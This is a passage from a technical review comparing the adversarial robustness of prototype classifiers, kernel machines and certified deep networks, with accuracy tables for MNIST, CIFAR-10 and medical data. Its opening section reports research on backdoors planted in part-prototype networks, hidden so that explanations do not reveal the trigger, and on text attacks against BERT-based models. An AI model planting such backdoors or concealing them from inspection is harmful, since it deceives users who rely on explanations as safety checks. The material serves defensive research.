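An attacker who can alter the model can also corrupt its explanations with little loss of accuracy. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a part-prototype network for recognising birds, replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, and briefly retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 86.1 to 83.6 per cent with one embedding network and from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent with another. The model's explanations now matched a bird's eye to a headlight or a black wing to a car door. Image patches that are close in the embedding can evidently look very different to a person.

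Their second attack plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the label whenever an image contains a certain small pattern. They retrained PIP-Net, another part-prototype network, on medical images with the pattern in a corner and the label reversed. In one version, the training kept the active prototypes close to those for the untouched image, so that the explanation would not reveal the pattern. This version changed the label in 75 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and network. Another version let the explanation change, which could produce convincing but false evidence for the new label. It succeeded in 78 to 97 per cent of cases.

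Both attacks require access to the model or its training, so neither is pure evasion. They matter to anyone who downloads a trained prototype network and inspects its prototypes as a safety check, because the prototypes come from images without the pattern and would not reveal the backdoor.

Baniecki and Biecek also tested whether PIP-Net would decline to classify images unlike its training data, as its designers intended. Models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays treated about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

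### Prototypes for text

An attacker can change a text by misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms, so a limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent for text. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) added between 2 and 64 prototypes to each of the language models BERT, Electra and the encoder of BART. The prototype versions measure the distance from a text's embedding to each prototype, and a final linear layer turns these distances into a label. The researchers compared these versions with the plain models under five black-box attacks, using news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews.

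When the attacks targeted each model directly, the prototype version was harder to evade in every combination of model, dataset and attack. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attacks on BERT by DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

| Texts and attack | Plain BERT | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| News, DeepWordBug | 78.0 | 42.6 |
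| News, TextFooler | 88.8 | 70.5 |
| Film reviews, DeepWordBug | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 99.9 | 79.8 |

These figures are for the best settings of the prototype models, which Sourati and colleagues chose for robustness from up to 270 combinations for each language model. On altered texts that had already fooled other models, the prototype models beat the plain models in 93.7 per cent of conditions with the best settings, but in only 31.2 per cent when results were averaged over all settings. Similarly, the prototype models did better on the amount of text an attacker had to change in 71 per cent of conditions with the best settings and 31 per cent with the average. Their advantage in success rates under direct attack depended less on the settings and also appeared in the averages.

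Models with only two prototypes were less robust, and so were models trained to keep texts tightly clustered around their prototypes. Designers use such clustering to make prototypes easier to interpret, so interpretability and robustness can conflict. Training the plain models on altered texts protected them better than prototypes did in 71.2 per cent of conditions, but it requires having such texts.

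The prototypes did help explain individual failures. The model correctly classified an encyclopedia entry about a sixth-century Welsh saint as describing a person. TextFooler then changed "saint" to "street" in one place and shortened it to "St" in another. After these changes, the two most influential prototypes were associated with places instead of people, and the model classified the entry as describing a place.

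## How prototype and kernel classifiers compare with deep networks

Most comparisons between prototype classifiers and deep networks use MNIST or CIFAR-10. On MNIST, prototype classifiers are competitive with deep networks against Euclidean perturbations but less robust when the attacker may change every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, they do worse mainly because they mislabel about half of the unmodified photographs. Deep networks have improved a great deal since these comparisons appeared in 2020 and 2022.

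### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Robustness figures are comparable only if they refer to the same test data, norm and perturbation size. The comparison must also include clean accuracy. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10 per cent of them with or without an attack, because no perturbation can change its output. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly labelled images that withstand attack, so either factor can make it low.

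Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. One model is therefore proven more robust than another only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. The two bounds coincide for Euclidean prototypes but are often 15 to 20 percentage points apart for networks.

### Euclidean changes to handwritten digits

The table compares models on MNIST for perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.58, with figures in per cent. Most of the figures come from Voráček and Hein. The last row, from Saralajew and colleagues, is for a network trained with random noise, whose certificates hold only with high probability.

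| Model | Unmodified | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on distances to planes | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| One nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| GloRo network | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| Network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |
| Network with local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3 | 55.8 | 78.2 |
| BCP network | 92.4 | 47.9 | 64.7 |
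| CAP network | 88.1 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| Network trained with noise | 98.9 | 69.0 | about 90 |

GloRo has the best deterministic certificates among the networks. It limits its Lipschitz constant and has an extra output that serves as a reject option. This output has the highest score whenever the gap between the top two class scores is too small for a certificate.

The prototypes have the highest guaranteed (certified) accuracy in the table, ten points above GloRo's. Attacks show that they are more robust than the BCP and CAP networks, whose accuracy fell below 73 per cent. The other networks may be more or less robust than the prototypes. GloRo's true robust accuracy, for example, could be anywhere from 62.8 to 81.9 per cent.

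The networks might also have done better with more tuning. Voráček and Hein trained the orthogonal network themselves, using an architecture its designers built for CIFAR-10. They padded the digits with black pixels to fit it, and acknowledge that this is probably not the best adaptation. But they tried 20 settings and reported the highest certified accuracy reached at any point in training, which favours the network.

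Networks with randomised smoothing can have higher certified accuracy than the prototype classifiers at some perturbation sizes. The table shows the certified accuracy of two smoothed networks by Jongheon Jeong and colleagues that use noise with different standard deviations σ.

| Model | Unmodified | Size 1.5 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 97.3 | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Smoothed network, σ = 0.5 | 98.7 | 81.8 | 0 |
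| Smoothed network, σ = 1 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 44.9 |

The zero at size 2 reflects a limit of the method, not successful attacks. The method certifies perturbations up to size σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p is a lower confidence limit on the winning label's share of the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Even if all of 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.99993 at 99.9 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the largest size that can be certified is therefore about 1.9. More noise raises this maximum but makes the digits harder to recognise.

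### An attacker who can choose the norm

A defender may not know which kind of perturbation to expect. Voráček and Hein compared their Euclidean prototypes with MMR-Universal, a network that Croce and Hein had trained to resist all three kinds. The table gives MNIST results in per cent. The network's clean accuracy was 97.0 per cent, almost the same as the prototypes'.

| Attacker's limit | Prototypes (exact) | Network, certified | Network, under attack |
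|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1 | 96.2 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| ℓ2, 0.3 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Any of the three | 85.8 | 79.2 | 87.6 |

The prototypes are demonstrably more robust in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and the network is more robust in ℓ∞. If the attacker can choose the norm, the prototypes have the better guarantee, but it is not known which classifier is actually more robust. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier reached only 78.3 per cent in the last test.

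On CIFAR-10, with perturbation sizes suited to photographs, the network's accuracy against an attacker with a free choice was 35.4 to 36.2 per cent, and GLVQ's was 35.2 per cent. GLVQ is a simple Euclidean model and the network was designed for the task, so this near tie is one of the better results for prototypes, although both models are too inaccurate to be of much use.

### Small changes to every pixel

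When the attacker can change every pixel of an MNIST digit by up to 0.3, the best networks are clearly ahead. The table combines Voráček and Hein's results with those for the robust trees in Saralajew and colleagues' comparison. Both prototype models use ℓ∞ distance.

| Model | Unmodified | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 96.3 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 94.7 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
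| Robust boosted trees | 97.3 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| ReLU-stability network | 97.3 | 80.7 | 92.1 |
| CROWN-IBP network | 98.2 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 98.6 | 93.1 | 95.3 |

The two best networks are certified robust on 12 percentage points more of the images than GLVQ, and they also have better clean accuracy. GLVQ's upper and lower bounds are only 0.2 points apart, so a tighter proof could not close this gap.

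The ℓ∞-distance network is closely related to prototype classifiers. Each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored vector, then passes the result to the next layer. The network's high ℓ∞ robustness is therefore compatible with measuring distances to stored vectors. Unlike this network, GLVQ does not stack such units in several layers.

Whether the comparison turns in favour of prototypes as perturbations grow, as Saralajew and colleagues argue, depends on the network. The CAP network certified more images than GLVQ at size 0.1 but far fewer at 0.3, where it certified 56.9 per cent and GLVQ, by its original margin, certified 79.4 per cent. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network on interval bounds like those used to verify support vector machines, increased its lead over GLVQ from about 4 points at size 0.1 to 7 at 0.2 and 12.5 at 0.3.

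### Photographs in 2020

The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10 used ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, again with ℓ∞ distance for GLVQ.

| Model | Unmodified | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 40.7 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Robust boosted trees | 41.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| ReLU-stability network | 40.5 | 20.3 | 26.8 |
| CAP network | 28.7 | 21.8 | not reported |
| IBP network | 49.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

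The gap between IBP and GLVQ was larger with perturbations of only 2/255. IBP had certificates for 50.0 per cent of the images and GLVQ for 34.5 per cent.

All these models look weak now, but by 2020 standards GLVQ performed close to several serious attempts at certifying a network. All of them gave up a lot of clean accuracy.

### Networks in 2026

Since then, certified networks have become far more accurate. In *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), no layer of the network can increase the distance between two inputs. Earlier designs needed a lot of computation to maintain this property during training. LipNeXt maintains it by keeping its weight matrices within the set of matrices that preserve lengths, which made it practical to train models with over a billion parameters.

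The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have developed for ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255 (about 0.14). The last column divides certified accuracy by clean accuracy. The figures for GLVQ and for Voráček and Hein's prototypes are exact, while GTLVQ's certificate uses the hypothesis margin, which is looser.

| Model | Unmodified | Certified | Certified share of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 48.6 | 41.5 | 85% |
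| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 49.2 | 41.9 | 85% |
| GTLVQ | 59.5 | 44.0 | 74% |
| CAP network | 61.2 | 52.0 | 85% |
| GloRo network | 77.0 | 58.4 | 76% |
| Network with local Lipschitz bounds | 77.4 | 60.7 | 78% |
| Network trained with noise | 80.5 | 65.6 | 81% |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | about 82 | about 73 | 89% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 86% |
| LipNeXt with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 88% |

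At three times this perturbation size, the largest LipNeXt model still has certificates for 55.8 per cent of the images, which is more than GLVQ labels correctly without an attack. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best model from Hu and colleagues had 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at size 36/255. Another version had certificates for 22.4 per cent of the images at size 1. Saralajew and colleagues expected prototypes to struggle on ImageNet without carefully designed features.

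*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits leading certified results for ℓ∞ perturbations to smoothing, whose Euclidean certificates are converted using norm inequalities. The same conversion extends LipNeXt's Euclidean certificates of 108/255 to changes of about 1.9/255 in every pixel. LipNeXt therefore guarantees 55.8 per cent accuracy at that size, whereas the exact figure for Euclidean GLVQ at 2/255 is 35.2 per cent.

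Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, report a best accuracy under attack of 74 per cent on CIFAR-10. They do not state the norm or size of the attack, but the usual benchmark is ℓ∞ at 8/255, where GLVQ reached 20 per cent. The record network trained on 300 million generated images. Its developers estimate that reaching human-like accuracy of about 90 per cent would take roughly a billion times as much computation, so attacks on photographs remain unsolved for networks too.

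The MNIST results may also be out of date. Hu and colleagues did not test LipNeXt on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 results don't show whether it would outperform the prototypes on MNIST at ℓ2 size 1.58.

### What a certificate costs

In 2020, GLVQ's clearest advantage was that its certificates took little compute. The table shows how many passes through the model each method, and also LipNeXt, needed to certify one CIFAR-10 image.

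| Method | Passes | Parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 1 | 3.9 million | certain |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 3.1 million | certain |
| CAP network | at least 3,073 | 4.2 million | certain |
| Network trained with noise | 100 | 1.4 million | with high probability |
| Randomised smoothing | 100,100 | 1.7 million | with high probability |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 256 or 512 million | certain |

Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues note that most studies of it therefore certify at most 1,000 test images, typically with a false certificate rate of up to 0.1 per cent.

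Networks with a known Lipschitz constant now also certify an image in a single pass. Brau and colleagues explain that if changing the input never moves the vector of class scores farther than the input moves, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. A gap of 1 therefore certifies perturbations up to about 0.71.

GLVQ's hypothesis margin follows the same pattern, so GLVQ can be seen as a single-layer Lipschitz classifier. If each class's score is minus the distance from the input to that class's nearest prototype, the score changes by at most the distance the input moves. One score can fall by that amount while another rises by the same amount, so the gap between them must be divided by 2 to get the certified radius. A gap of 1 certifies perturbations up to 0.5.

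One pass through LipNeXt still takes much more computation than comparing an image with 1,280 prototypes, and the difference in training is even larger. Voráček and Hein trained their prototypes in a few hours on a laptop, while the largest ImageNet version of LipNeXt needed about 18 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors for a single pass through the training data.

Prototype certificates are also easier to compute correctly. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found errors in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST images at size 1.58, yet attacks of that size succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct. This shows that a program can issue false certificates even when the theorem behind it is sound, though it does not prove GloRo's published figure of 62.8 per cent wrong.

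Brau and colleagues also warn that a common estimate of how far a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes certificates too large. GLVQ with ordinary distances needs no such estimate, but anyone who divides a GMLVQ margin by the largest stretch of Ω faces the same problem.

### Medical and genetic data

In their supplement, Saralajew and colleagues compared GLVQ with boosted decision trees and stumps (trees with a single split) on three non-image datasets. These cover breast tumours, diabetes and the detection of certain RNA molecules, and have eight to ten features each. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent, with GLVQ using the ℓ∞ distance. AH marks the models of Andriushchenko and Hein, and C those of Chen and colleagues.

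| Model | Breast cancer, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Diabetes, ℓ∞ 0.05 | RNA, ℓ∞ 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 100 / 92.7 | 74.7 / 68.2 | 92.2 / 78.6 |
| Trees, AH | 99.3 / 93.4 | 72.7 / 64.3 | 93.1 / 78.6 |
| Stumps, AH | 94.9 / 89.1 | 72.7 / 68.2 | 88.8 / 77.4 |
| Trees, C | 99.3 / 86.9 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 89.8 / 75.8 |
| Stumps, C | 91.2 / 83.2 | 76.6 / 69.5 | 88.4 / 76.8 |

GLVQ is first or close to first on all three datasets. On the small breast cancer and diabetes test sets, it trails the best model by only one and two cases respectively, though choosing the best of several training runs may have inflated its scores. The tie on the RNA data is firmer evidence because that test set has over 270,000 examples.

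GLVQ achieved this with 8 to 16 prototypes in total, few enough for a person to inspect. The comparison supports GLVQ as an alternative to robust trees, but it included no neural networks, so it doesn't show how either method would compare with a certified network on such data.

### Kernel machines and malware

None of the tables above includes a kernel machine, and direct comparisons with networks are scarce. In the 2013 PDF experiment, a small network seemed harder to evade than the support vector machines until the attackers added the density term. The 2017 bound by Hein and Andriushchenko applies to both kernel machines and networks with one hidden layer, but it predates all the certified networks discussed here.

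Saralajew and colleagues' 2024 tests of RBF networks, which score inputs much as Gaussian kernel machines do, offer some indirect evidence of how kernel machines compare with deep networks. On MNIST, the RBF networks were 29.9 per cent accurate under attacks of ℓ2 size 1.58. The GloRo network's certified accuracy at that size is more than twice as high, so GloRo is demonstrably more robust. However, the RBF networks were not trained for robustness, and a kernel machine designed to resist attacks might do much better.

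There appears to be no published study that attacks both an LVQ model and a deep network on the same malware or intrusion data. This is a serious gap, because the changes an attacker can make in these applications have little in common with small changes to pixels.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 method that certifies the robustness of malware classifiers, and Brau and colleagues describe text networks that certify their predictions against a limited number of edits, such as inserted or deleted characters. A prototype classifier that compared files or texts by edit distance would get a comparable certificate from its hypothesis margin, because edit distance obeys the triangle inequality.

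### Why the results differ

Simple decision boundaries mainly make a model easier to certify. They don't fully explain the good results of prototypes, because the one-nearest-neighbour classifier and RSLVQ have similarly simple boundaries but are much less robust than GLVQ. The prototypes' lead over networks in certified accuracy on MNIST is partly due to easier certification, since their figures are exact while those of the networks come from conservative proofs.

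Low clean accuracy explains most of the deficit on photographs under small Euclidean perturbations. GLVQ keeps 85 per cent of its correct labels at size 36/255, about the same proportion as LipNeXt, but it starts with far fewer. This comparison somewhat favours GLVQ, since the photographs it classifies correctly are probably the easier ones. Low clean accuracy does not fully explain the deficit under ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, where GLVQ keeps only half of its correct labels and IBP keeps almost two-thirds.

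Putting prototypes on top of a network raises clean accuracy, but so far these classifiers have lost their certificates of robustness to pixel changes. Networks like LipNeXt could restore the certificates because they cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so a GLVQ margin in the embedding also gives a certificate for the image.

Matching the classifier's distance to the attacker's norm makes a large difference on MNIST, where Euclidean GLVQ's accuracy collapsed under large ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ∞ version's did not. On CIFAR-10 the effect depends on the perturbation size. Euclidean GLVQ is slightly better at 2/255 (35.2 per cent, against at most 34.5 for the ℓ∞ version), probably because it labels more unmodified images correctly. At 8/255 the ℓ∞ version is better, at 20.4 per cent against at most 15.8. A mismatched distance cannot explain why networks do better in the ℓ∞ norm,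 because the prototype models in those comparisons already used the ℓ∞ distance.

Some prototype classifiers may look robust because fewer people have tried to break them. This cannot be true of Euclidean GLVQ, whose figures do not depend on any attack, and for GLVQ with ℓ∞ distance at most a fraction of a percentage point is in doubt. The concern is reasonable for GTLVQ, whose certified accuracy on MNIST is far below its accuracy under attack, and more serious for kernel machines and deep prototype models, most of which have no useful certificates. Weak attacks can also make deep networks look more robust than they are. Voráček and Hein used AutoAttack on the orthogonal network and warn that the other networks in their MNIST comparison faced weaker attacks.

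The difference in effort is greater for defence. Networks have benefited from years of work on architectures, from models a hundred times larger and from millions of generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set raises a network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 per cent. The prototype models trained on the standard datasets, to which Saralajew and colleagues applied small random shifts and rotations. More data might help prototypes too, but it would not make pixel-by-pixel distance suitable for photographs.
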